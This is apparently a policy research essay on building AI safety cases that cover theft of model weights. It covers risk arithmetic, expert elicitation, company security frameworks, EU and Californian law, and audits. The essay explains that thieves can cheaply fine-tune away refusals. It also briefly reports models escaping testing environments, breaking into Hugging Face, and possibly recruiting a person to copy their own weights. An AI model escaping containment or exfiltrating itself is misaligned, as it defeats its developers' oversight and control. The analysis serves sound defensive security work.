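The argument also causes a problem when every company uses it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each relaxes its security because the other's model is an easier target or will soon be public. Each can truthfully say it adds little to the risk the other created, but the chance that someone steals such a model goes up. A developer should therefore report its total both with and without the allowance for open models. The figure with the allowance shows what its own model adds, and the difference between the two shows how much of the result depends on other companies.

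### When the thief is not the likely misuser

Google has another reason to expect less harm from theft. It says people with low to medium resources would probably gain the most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But such people are unlikely to match the ability of RAND's OC3 attackers, such as criminal gangs, to steal weights. A state's intelligence agency could steal the model but may already employ weapons scientists.

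This is a good argument as long as the thief keeps the copy. To allow for the chance that it spreads, a developer can write

*H* = *h*₁ + *q* × *h*₂

where *h*₁ is the harm the thief does, *q* is the chance that likely misusers get to use the model while it still adds danger, and *h*₂ is the harm they would do with it. The worked example assumed that they always would. Suppose instead that the thief does 2 units of harm and the misusers would do 50. If *q* is 10%, *H* is only 7, theft adds about 0.13, and the total is 0.53. If *q* is 50%, the total rises to 0.91. The case fails once *q* is above about 59%.

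The right value of *q* depends on the thief. An intelligence agency that wants an advantage over its rivals has good reason to keep the model secret, though someone could steal it from the agency. A ransomware gang may publish the weights if the victim refuses to pay. Selling copies has limited appeal because every buyer can resell them, and the price would soon fall. A criminal who wants a steady income would do better to host the model and charge for access, much as "LLMjacking" gangs already resell access to AI services. Misusers could then use the model without a copy of the weights, so *q* should include rented access.

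The cost of computing power limits this less than one might expect. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need 16 processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each. If each processor rented for $3 an hour, running the model would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. That monthly cost exceeds the novice's entire budget in Clymer and colleagues' example. But a novice who needs only a few hundred answers could probably get them in a day, for about $1,150.

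Using somebody else's copy is cheaper still, because a host can share its machines among many customers. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. So the need for hardware limits how many people can host a stolen model much more than how many can use it. People without that hardware can also soon get the same abilities from smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics processor match the best models within a year.

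Some people can take the weights and are likely to gain from them, such as an engineer who has access but knows no biology. A developer that relies on Google's argument should therefore estimate the risk from insiders separately. AI hacking tools may also let some outsiders with few resources steal the weights.

The argument does not work for hacking, because the groups best able to steal a model are also skilled at using it to attack others. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model, but still recommends the same level of security as for weapons. It argues that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, so the harm that stronger security would do to innovation is probably not justified. This is an argument for a smaller *h*₁, but the developer would need to show that defenders could respond before the thief attacked.

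### Failures that happen together

Multiplying *p* by *s* gives the right answer only if *s* is the chance of removal for people who have managed to steal the weights. They are likely to be more skilled than the average attacker.

Suppose that either a skilled or an unskilled group targets the company each year, with equal odds. The skilled group has a 3.8% chance of stealing the model and always removes the safeguards. The unskilled group has a 0.2% chance and never removes them. On average, the chance of theft is 2% and the chance of removal is 50%, which gives a 1% chance of a stripped model. But nearly all the thefts are by the skilled group, so the true chance is

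½ × 3.8% × 100% + ½ × 0.2% × 0% = 1.9%

A developer that multiplied the averages would report a total of 0.90 and pass. The correct total is 1.35.

A company will make a similar error if it multiplies its average chance of theft by its average lead over open models. The result will be too low because thieves have the most reason to steal a model when it is far ahead of anything public, which is also when *H* is largest.

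Adding expected harms across routes is safer than multiplying estimates within one. The total is correct even if the routes tend to fail together, as long as the developer doesn't count the same harm twice. Double counting could occur if a stolen copy became freely available, because misusers would then have less reason to use the interface.

The sum is an average, so it doesn't show how much harm theft could do in a single year. In the worked example, theft does no harm in 98.1% of years and 50 units of harm in the other 1.9%. One flaw in widely used cloud software could also expose several companies' models in the same week, and an intruder who stays hidden could take next year's model as well as this year's. The developer should report the harm in a bad year alongside the average, because a government might accept an average of 1.0 unit a year but not a 1.9% chance of 50 units in one year.

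### A theft probability that nobody can measure

The 2% chance of theft is the least certain number in the example. A developer might believe only that the true value lies between 0.2% and 10%. The total would then range from 0.5 to 5.15, so a reviewer would learn very little from the midpoint alone.

It is more useful to calculate the break-even value, the chance of theft at which the total exactly reaches the threshold. If *T* is the threshold and *I* is the risk from the interface, it is

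*p* = (*T* − *I*) / (*s* × *H*) = (1.0 − 0.4) / (0.95 × 50) ≈ 1.26%

The developer now only has to show that the chance of theft is below 1.26% a year, or about one theft every 79 years, instead of defending an exact estimate.

That is still more than the historical record can show. By the formula used earlier for undetected insider cases, even if every theft came to light, the industry would need about 240 company-years without one to be 95% confident that the yearly rate was below 1.26%. Ten companies would take 24 years to accumulate that many, and their security and attackers would have changed long before then.

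Attack exercises can't show it directly either. If 20 serious operations target the company each year, its defences would have to stop about 99.94% of them. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the company would need to see about 4,700 independent attempts fail. A real exercise might include a handful. It can reveal that security is much worse than the company thought, or that a particular route is closed, but it cannot distinguish a 1% chance of theft from a 3% chance.

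The break-even value shows how much the other arguments matter. If open models will catch up in three months, the developer only has to show that the chance of theft is below about 5%. If the lead is a full year but misusers have only a 10% chance of getting the model from the thief, the limit is about 9%. Security experts might agree that the developer meets one of these looser limits even if they could never agree that it meets the 1.26% limit.

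The developer will have to rely on expert judgement for the rest, as Clymer and colleagues do for several inputs to their uplift model. It should ask experts specifically for the chance that someone outside the company copies this model's weights in the next 12 months, given these defences. Experts should answer separately before they discuss the question, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the other estimates. They should see the results of attack exercises, including those that reflect badly on the developer, and at least some of the experts should not work for the developer. It also helps to ask them to predict events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether the next test team will reach the servers that hold the weights. The developer should rely less on the theft estimates of experts who do badly on those predictions.

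How the developer combines the answers can decide whether the case passes. Suppose five experts put the chance of theft at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The case passes with the median of 1%, which gives a total of 0.875, but fails with the mean of 2.88%, which gives a total of about 1.77. A developer that considers all five experts equally credible should use the mean, because expected harm depends on the high estimates as well as the low ones. It should also publish the individual answers, because an average can hide disagreement, as it would have with RAND's experts, who were far apart on stopping the most capable states.

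Two of the five experts in this example put the chance of theft above the break-even value. A reviewer can therefore conclude that the developer hasn't shown the risk to be below the threshold, without deciding which experts are right. Before claiming that the model is safe even allowing for theft, the developer would have to improve its security, make the stripped model less dangerous, or find evidence that changes those two experts' minds.

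## What frameworks, security levels and laws require

In the last section's worked example, the safety case can tolerate a 2.4% chance per year of the weights being stolen if a thief's attempt to remove the safeguards works half the time. If removal works 95% of the time, the limit falls to about 1.26%. So a developer that discovers its model's refusals are easy to remove should need better security.

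No leading company has published a rule that automatically changes the required security level when new evidence about tampering emerges. Companies' frontier safety frameworks link dangerous capabilities to required protections. Anthropic and Google both tie security to what a model can do, as does OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026).

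This omission matters less if a company already assumes that any thief can remove the model's safeguards, because further evidence cannot raise its estimate of that risk. Google and Anthropic come close to assuming this, while OpenAI is less explicit.

| Text | Security for the weights | Attackers it covers | Does easy removal raise the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard (2025) | High protection against most thieves | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | No, capability sets it |
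| Anthropic, industry recommendations (2026) | From basic precautions up to about SL4 | Small teams at first, later teams backed by leading states | Indirectly, through the argument a developer has to make |
| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | Level 2+ for misuse, 3 or 4 for AI research | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at 2+ | No, Google assumes removal is possible |
| OpenAI, both frameworks | A list of controls with no level | "External and internal adversaries" | No stated link |
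| EU Code of Practice | A goal the developer sets | At least insiders and non-state outsiders | Perhaps, if it undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
| California's frontier AI law | Whatever practices the developer publishes | Internal and external parties | No |

### Assuming that a thief can remove the safeguards

Google says most directly that releasing or tampering with the weights may let people remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". This covers both built-in and external safeguards, whether someone copies the model or alters it in place. For refusals, the experiments on open-weight models would justify a stronger word than "may".

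Anthropic's ASL-3 report gives a different reason to protect the weights. According to the experts Anthropic consulted, making a chemical or biological weapon is a long process that often fails, so an attacker would need a model's help many times. On a hosted service, each conversation gives the monitors another chance to notice the attacker. A thief running the model on private servers could ask follow-up questions for months without anyone seeing them. Theft would therefore be dangerous even if the model's refusals were fairly hard to remove.

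OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities on versions of its models that almost never refuse, which is a sensible way to account for copies whose safeguards have been removed. But it adjusts the tests to the access it expects people to have, for example by fine-tuning a model "if the weights will be released". Theft presumably doesn't count as expected access, so the tests of a closed model may omit the extra training that a well-funded thief could do, and that OpenAI itself did before it published gpt-oss. OpenAI partly makes up for this by treating any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

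OpenAI requires a model it has already tested to go through the process again if the company starts offering fine-tuning for it or publishes its weights, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. It would make sense to treat a suspected theft the same way, since a thief gets at least as much access as a fine-tuning customer.

### Which thieves have to fail

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has the clearest list of attackers. It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and basic insiders. It includes state programmes only if they use broad techniques that aren't aimed at Anthropic specifically. The standard leaves out states that target the company, more privileged insiders, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days.

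Because that last exclusion depends on an attacker's resources, the standard has become harder to meet since May 2025, even though its wording hasn't changed. Few groups could find zero-days then. AI models have since made them much easier to find, but a small gang that uses such a model still lacks state-level resources, so it remains in scope.

Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls to meet the standard, including software that blocks unapproved programs on staff computers and decoy systems that reveal intruders. It also introduced preliminary limits on outbound data, which it expects to tighten. Other companies that host its models must have equivalent controls, which matters because a thief could target their copies instead. About 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security, within the 5–10% range it had anticipated. These details are useful background, but they don't show that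 a criminal gang would fail to steal the models. Anthropic mentions simulated attacks in its report but doesn't publish how far the attackers got.

The standard also depends on a capability test. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed it, and said it might drop the extra protections if the model turned out to be less dangerous than feared. If someone had shown at the time that Opus 4's refusals could be removed in ten minutes, that alone would not have changed the security the policy required.

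#### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is easy to misread because it sets the company's own plans beside its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Three of the four capability thresholds involve theft:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What Anthropic recommends for every frontier developer |
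|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that neither product use nor theft makes catastrophe significantly more likely, with precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert-backed teams make new and far worse weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with security at about SL4 |
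| Do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research and full logging of critical AI development | The same argument even for teams that leading states support, with security at about SL4 |

Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it. The precautions recommended at this level are modest, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates.

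SL4 and ASL-3 first differ in the second row. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, whereas ASL-3 doesn't have to stop a state that targets Anthropic. Anthropic could keep every promise in its plan and still lose the weights to the attackers its recommendation is about. "At least as strong" allows Anthropic to do better, but a safety case can only count security that exists.

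Anthropic defends this split as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses to improve its protections while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. This may be a good reason to keep developing models, but it doesn't make the weights harder to steal, so the safety case should still include the full risk from theft.

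Whether SL4 is the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't part of a credible safety regime. If two rival powers joined such a regime, companies in each would no longer have to treat the other as a threat to their weights. A developer that relied on this agreement instead of technical security would need evidence that the agreement works.

These recommendations come closest to making security depend on evidence of how well safeguards resist tampering. Earlier versions listed required controls. In version 3.0, Anthropic instead asks developers for an argument, which must cover stolen and modified weights at the two higher thresholds. If a model's refusals are easy to remove, its developer can't rely on them and has to show either that thieves will fail to get the weights or that the model would do little harm without its refusals. If someone invented safeguards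 that still worked after theft, a developer could argue for less security.

Anthropic published three further revisions by the end of May 2026 and mentioned no change to the SL4 recommendation in its notes on them. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, however, so the recommendation could apply to different models. Anthropic also reported in April that it had launched its "moonshot" security projects, the ambitious research in the bottom row of the table, but launching them does not yet provide protection.

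#### Google's levels

Google recommends its own security level, 2+, for models that could cause severe harm through weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as round-the-clock incident response, checks for tampering with training data, and test attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups.

The recommended level rises to 3 once a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and to 4 once it can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. So Google recommends stronger security for a model that speeds up AI research than for one that helps with biological weapons. This is partly because Google thinks the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal a model, as covered in the last section.

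Google gives another reason for stopping at level 3 in the first of these research cases. It expects the speed-up to come from models working inside larger systems, which would make the weights alone less valuable to a thief. This is plausible, since a company's internal tools may be hard to use elsewhere. But software takes up far less space than weights, so an intruder who could copy terabytes of weights could probably take much of the surrounding code too, and a limit on outbound data would barely slow the copying of that code. A developer that uses this argument should show that it protects the rest of the system separately.

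Google says its levels refer to RAND's goals, not RAND's lists of measures. In principle this is more demanding, but it gives outsiders less to check. A reviewer who reads "security level 3" in one of Google's safety cases should ask why Google thinks a criminal gang would fail to steal the weights.

#### OpenAI's list of controls

OpenAI requires its published security practices for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. These include layered defences, strict limits on staff access, approval by several people for critical changes, and continuous monitoring. The newer framework has similar measures. OpenAI encrypts the weights, logs who uses them, limits how fast people can query unreleased parameters, and restricts outgoing connections from the environments where models run.

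These measures are sensible, and several resemble those in RAND's benchmarks. But OpenAI gives neither a RAND level nor a list of attackers like Anthropic's, so a reader can't tell whether it believes it could stop a ransomware gang, a foreign intelligence agency or both. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch criticized this gap and asked OpenAI to publish the results of attack exercises, for example that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. Such results would be far more useful in a safety case than another listed control.

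### When a competitor's security sets the standard

Google can accept a model whose security falls below the level it recommends if it judges the protection adequate for another reason. For example, the protection may match or exceed that of other models "with similar capabilities or risk profiles", or the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the risks.

Suppose three companies have models that call for level 3, and all three are at level 2. Each could call its security adequate because it matches the other two. None would have to improve its protections, even though none has lowered them. Google says that its recommendations work only if the whole field adopts them, but under this clause every company could stay below the recommended level.

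It is also unclear which models Google would use for comparison. If it used the best-protected one, the clause would raise security. If it could use any comparable model, the company with the weakest security could set the standard for everyone. Google would also have to know how well its competitors protect their weights, which they have good reason not to publish in detail.

For a safety case, matching a competitor is at best evidence that the model adds little to an existing risk. A reviewer can't use it to judge how likely someone is to steal this model. A developer that relied on the clause would therefore have to state its top-level claim in terms of added risk and explain why a thief who could steal either model wouldn't take both.

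OpenAI has a similar clause with stricter conditions. It may lower its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause refers to "safeguards", which OpenAI uses elsewhere in the framework for both safety and security controls, so it probably covers the protection of weights too.

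The public announcement is the most valuable of these conditions because it would let reviewers see that the standard had changed and put pressure on the other developer to explain itself.

Anthropic addresses this problem in its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing risks that other developers would create anyway, it has to explain the comparison and say what it did to raise public awareness of the danger. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small, and a reviewer needs to know both the absolute risk and the added risk.

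Anthropic has also made commitments that push in the other direction. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing AI that could transform research, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and delay development until it has one. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying development if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily pause development.

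The first two commitments are strong but hard to trigger. Companies keep their best models secret for months, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close. The third could apply now. If another developer proved that it could limit outbound data much more tightly at an affordable cost, Anthropic would have to try to do the same.

### Theft usually falls outside the safety case

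Google requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels for misuse, and a governance body must accept the remaining risk before outsiders can use the model. Google uses the safety case to assess what it calls deployment mitigations, such as refusal training, monitoring and account checks. It assesses the security of the weights separately, through test attacks and other reviews, and doesn't require a safety case for it.

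This division makes sense inside a large company, because different teams do the work, but each team can rely on the other without anyone checking the whole argument. The deployment team assumes that no attacker has the weights. The security team chooses a security level based on what the model could do, and may accept a lower one because competitors do. Someone still has to ask whether the remaining chance of theft, combined with the harm a stolen model could do without its safeguards, is acceptable. Google's framework doesn't require its staff to ask this, though they could do so in the deployment assessment, where the listed factors include the likelihood that someone circumvents or deactivates the safeguards.

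OpenAI's Safeguards Report has a better structure for this purpose. For each way severe harm could occur, OpenAI has to list the safeguards and security controls that address it, with evidence that the safeguards work. An entry for theft could easily be added.

However, the claims OpenAI suggests for malicious users mostly assume a hosted model. They are that users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, that monitors will catch malicious users in time, and that only trustworthy people have access. If an attacker holds the weights, the second and third claims are false, and the first holds only if the developer has kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI lists filtering and unlearning as possible support for the first claim, but the tests it suggests are red-teaming and measures of jailbreak resistance. It doesn't mention trying to undo the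 safeguards by changing the weights.

#### What happened when OpenAI reached its highest threshold

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold above "High" for models that could create a new kind of severe danger. It requires safety and security controls for such models while they are still in development. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had any.

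OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. By mid-November two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI promised in August to develop the framework further, but the company does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The governance framework from May does not replace the older document, since OpenAI (2026) describes the older one as the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

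In practice, OpenAI strengthened its protections after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It isolated risky research work from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back permanent permissions for staff and software. It also began using its own models to attack the barriers continuously. Work involving Astra has to meet the strictest requirements, and much of it was still on hold in August because it did not yet meet them.

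The main aim of these changes was to keep models from escaping, but some should also hinder thieves. Copying terabytes from a research cluster is harder if the cluster can't reach the internet, and a stolen password is less useful if it carries few permissions. Still, a barrier that stops a model from escaping may not stop an engineer with approved access or an outsider who breaks in through a supplier. A safety case that cites the new barriers as protection against theft needs attack exercises in which testers try to steal the model.

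OpenAI's plans for safety cases have a similar focus. In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of models that misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers a model's research, employee use and public release stages. EconoTimes reported that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. Its account mentions no measures against weight theft.

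OpenAI could include one claim in a review before each stage, that the model copies existing at that stage are protected against specified attackers. A document written only before public release comes too late to protect earlier checkpoints.

The governance framework already requires OpenAI to write down why it accepts a model's remaining risk, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. Theft of the weights is an obvious such condition, and a reviewer should ask why if the justification for a highly capable closed model doesn't mention it.

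### European and Californian law

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet two sets of legal requirements, both of which mention model weights. The first is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The second is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which is mandatory.

The European code is closer to what a safety case needs. A developer that signs its safety chapter must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, so the duty still covers old checkpoints that nobody uses. The code doesn't prescribe a RAND level, and a company could satisfy the wording on attackers without promising to stop any state attacker.

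OpenAI's published framework contains no such goal. However, it only summarizes the full document that the code requires, so the goal may be in the unpublished part. Naming the kind of attacker a company plans for, as Anthropic and Google have both done, gives a thief very little help, though there are sound reasons to keep some security details secret.

The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is a fairly cautious legal version of the argument that open models catch up, because the open model must already exist. A safety case would still have to compare the two models on the particular dangerous skill.

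The code also covers tampering. It requires safety measures to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, but lets developers take into account how they distribute the model. A company that offers neither fine-tuning nor downloads could therefore argue that such attacks are irrelevant to its product. That argument again assumes that nobody will steal the weights.

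The code also requires a developer to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. OpenAI gives further training, new uses and serious incidents as examples. A test that removed the model's refusals in an hour should count too if the original justification relied on them surviving a theft, but not if the developer had already assumed that a thief could remove them.

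California requires less. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Presumably this includes the weights of a model that customers use through an API, because the developer hasn't released the weights themselves. Because the framework must address modification as well as transfer, it must cover an employee who secretly alters a model without copying it.

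The law requires developers to follow what they publish, but it sets no minimum level of security. This gives them a reason to be vague, since it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate access controls" than a promise of SL3. But developers must assess catastrophic risks from storing a model as well as from deploying it, so a developer that analysed only what customers might do would leave out part of what the law covers.

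The two sets of rules also differ on when a discovered theft must be reported. Under the European code, companies must report a serious security breach within about five days, and copying the weights is a named example. In California, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company whose weights were copied without such harm might therefore have to report the theft to European regulators but not under that part of California's law. Neither rule guarantees that the public would find out, so the lack of publicly known thefts will remain weak evidence that weights are not being stolen, even if every company obeys the law.

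EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped from testing environments. The suit shows that the state will go to court over AI safety, but it concerns escaping models and won't settle how well a developer must guard against thieves.

### Auditors and the SL5 standard

Under the White House accord of September 2026, six US companies are due to hire external auditors by the end of the year. How much this helps will depend on what the auditors examine, because they could confirm that a company follows its own framework without checking whether the framework would stop a capable attacker from stealing the model's weights.

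Existing audits often have this limit. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite SOC 2 and ISO 27001, widely used schemes in which outsiders check how a company manages its security. A certificate is decent evidence that controls exist and that staff maintain them, but poor evidence that the controls would stop a criminal gang with a million dollars, which the schemes weren't designed to test.

Anthropic's annual compliance review is also limited by design. It covers whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, not whether the outcome was safe. The external reviews of its Risk Reports go much further. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report, have 30 days to comment publicly, and can say whether they disagree with the company's conclusions. Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from doing this work. But an external review is compulsory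 only when a report covers models that could transform research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one and must approve the reviewers.

Auditors under the accord could do something similar for weight security. A company would tell them privately which attackers it claims to stop, where every dangerous checkpoint is, and the results of recent attack exercises. The auditors would then publish whether the evidence supports the claim, without describing the defences. This would also help with Google's clause about comparable models, because no company can reliably know how well the others protect their models.

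Companies have promised very little at SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. A standard for it appeared in May 2026, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not name the level as a requirement in their frameworks. Anthropic comes nearest, with its research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. ailabwatch had asked OpenAI only for a plan that would keep the option of SL5 open.

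It is reasonable to ask developers to keep the option of SL5 security open, because they can't add isolated networks and secure hardware in the week they discover that a model needs them. A developer whose next model might interest a leading intelligence agency could compare its planned data centres with the SL5 standard now and list the gaps in its safety case. Until it closes those gaps, the developer should state in the case that it does not cover a determined attack by such an agency.

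## Writing the argument, and the case against including it

A developer that admits its safety case does not cover the best-resourced spies still has to state what the case does cover. One way is to give white-box attackers their own branch of the argument, alongside the claims about customers who send prompts.

### A model branch

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the claim that the safeguards will stay in place had to cover theft as well as everything that could go wrong on the developer's own service. A reviewer can check the case more easily if that claim covers only the hosted service and a new branch starts from this one:

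*Access that anyone gains in the next 12 months, other than through the ordinary interface, will add less than B units of expected harm.*

Here *B* is the part of the overall threshold that the interface risk leaves unused, which was 0.6 units in the earlier worked example. Under this claim the branch needs the following:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
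| The developer has listed every dangerous copy and every route to it | An inventory of checkpoints, hosts and internal tools that an outsider has checked against the actual machines | A copy, host or tool missing from the list |
| Named attackers have at most a stated chance of copying the weights | Recent attack exercises by teams as capable as those attackers, plus expert estimates | A test team reaches the weights, or a stronger attacker becomes likely |
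| Insiders are unlikely to get dangerous help unnoticed | Unannounced tests by trusted staff from each group with access | A tester gets such help and nobody notices |
| Fine-tuning customers are unlikely to get it either | Tests by red-teamers who bought the service | A harmful tuned model passes the host's checks and answers dangerous requests |
| Attackers who get in remove the safeguards at most a stated share of the time | Independent tampering tests, unless the developer assumes they always succeed | A cheaper or more reliable way to remove them |
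| A stripped model adds at most a stated amount of harm | Tests of a helpful-only version with good tools and some training for harm | Better testers get much more out of the model |
| All the routes together add less than *B* | A calculation that gives ranges and allows for failures that happen together | A credible estimate that takes the total above *B* |

Each claim needs an argument that connects it to the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published safety case that puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyber attack, with no argument in between. For the theft claim, the argument might be that the testers were at least as skilled and well funded as a criminal gang, that they attacked every system in the inventory and failed, and that the systems have not changed since. A reviewer can then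 challenge each step. The second step will often be the weakest, because a test team may not have time to attack every system.

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) did something similar for ordinary devices. They took an outline safety case for a device like a medical infusion pump and asked how each claim would change if people might attack the device. They noted that safety cases often leave assumptions about the environment unstated, and wanted the cases to state who the attackers are and what resources they have.

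The outline by Bloomfield and colleagues includes a claim that the device a buyer receives is equivalent to the one evaluators tested. An AI developer needs a similar claim about checkpoints, because a thief may take one that nobody tested. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the case to consider malicious tampering with the evidence, such as a tool designed not to report what it finds. At an AI company, an engineer who plans to misuse a model might be able to edit the logs that support the insider claim.

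They also distinguish the threats a system's designers planned for from those they dismissed or never imagined. A developer that plans for criminal gangs could add a claim about what would happen if an intelligence agency got in. The claim would cover how soon the company would notice, whom it would warn, and what defenders could do with the warning. This may reduce the harm, even though it cannot recover the stolen copy of the model.

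The routes also overlap. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because outsiders can hack an insider. Shah and colleagues also mention that a misaligned model could recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights. The developer can cover this case under theft if its list of attackers mentions it.

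### Objections to the numbers

If a developer assumes that thieves always remove the safeguards, it may seem that no dangerous model could pass. This objection is hard to dismiss given Stein-Perlman's view that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would rush ahead. If every capable model fails, companies may stop taking the result seriously. Clymer and colleagues similarly worry about evaluations so conservative that they end up "crying wolf".

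But the assumption fixes only one of the three factors in the risk estimate. In the worked example, even if removal is certain, the case still passes if the chance of theft is below 1.2% a year. A model that adds little to what public models already offer can pass with much weaker security. Stein-Perlman also considered SL3 appropriate for the models of August 2025, so a model can be acceptable without reaching SL5.

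Some models would still fail, and they should. But withholding release would do little to prevent theft, because the weights exist from the start of training and a thief can take them before release. Release adds some exposure, since more hosts may hold copies. Deleting spare checkpoints, or improving security before training a more capable model, may reduce the risk more. If the company goes ahead anyway, a named executive should have to accept the stated risk.

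Another objection is that theft probabilities are guesses. Johnson and Kelly (2019) partly support this in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, where they write that likelihoods are harder to estimate for attacks than for accidents, and that this uncertainty has prevented researchers from finding a single meaningful measure of risk. An invented estimate, such as a 2% chance of theft, could also give managers false confidence.

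Johnson and Kelly still think probabilities are useful for showing how much confidence a system needs and how sensitive a conclusion is to its assumptions. The break-even chance of theft shows both. A safety case that claims to cover every copy of the model but leaves out theft in effect puts the chance of theft at zero, which is harder to defend than 2%.

### How much credit built-in safeguards earn

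The evidence on removal supports giving built-in safeguards no credit against an attacker who has the weights, unless independent testers with at least that attacker's likely budget have tried and failed to remove them. If the safeguards are cheap to remove, the safety case has to rest mainly on the security claim, or on evidence that the model would do little harm without them.

A developer can't rely on monitoring for unusual computer use to catch a thief removing the safeguards. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), removal takes so little computing power that it falls below any threshold for a "significant modification".

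How much a failed test attack supports a safety case depends on which attacker the case considers. Suppose outside testers spend $10,000 trying to remove a model's refusals and fail. This is some evidence that a lone hacker with the same budget who finds a leaked copy would fail too. It is very weak evidence that a gang with $1 million would fail, because the gang could afford 100 such attempts using different methods.

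Testers should at least match the attacker's budget, but a few failed attempts prove little. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident only that each attempt has less than about a 14% chance of working. At 14%, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 20 attempts has less than a 10% chance overall, the testers would need about 570 failures. Even 570 failures of one method wouldn't be enough, because the attacker may use another.

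The burden of proof also makes the rule asymmetrical. Easy removal on similar open-weight models is enough to deny a closed model the credit, but to earn it, the developer has to have its own model tested, even if a similar open-weight model resists removal.

A developer that filtered its training data should count the benefit in the argument about harm, and not again in the argument about removal. Developers can give built-in safeguards more credit against customers who fine-tune the model if tests of the fine-tuning service support it.

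### One case, two cases or an exclusion

A developer can put this branch in the same document as its argument about ordinary misuse. Anthropic comes close to this design when it recommends that the industry make one strong argument covering both product use and theft. A reviewer of a combined case can see the total risk and notice if a company has spent heavily on classifiers while leaving its servers exposed.

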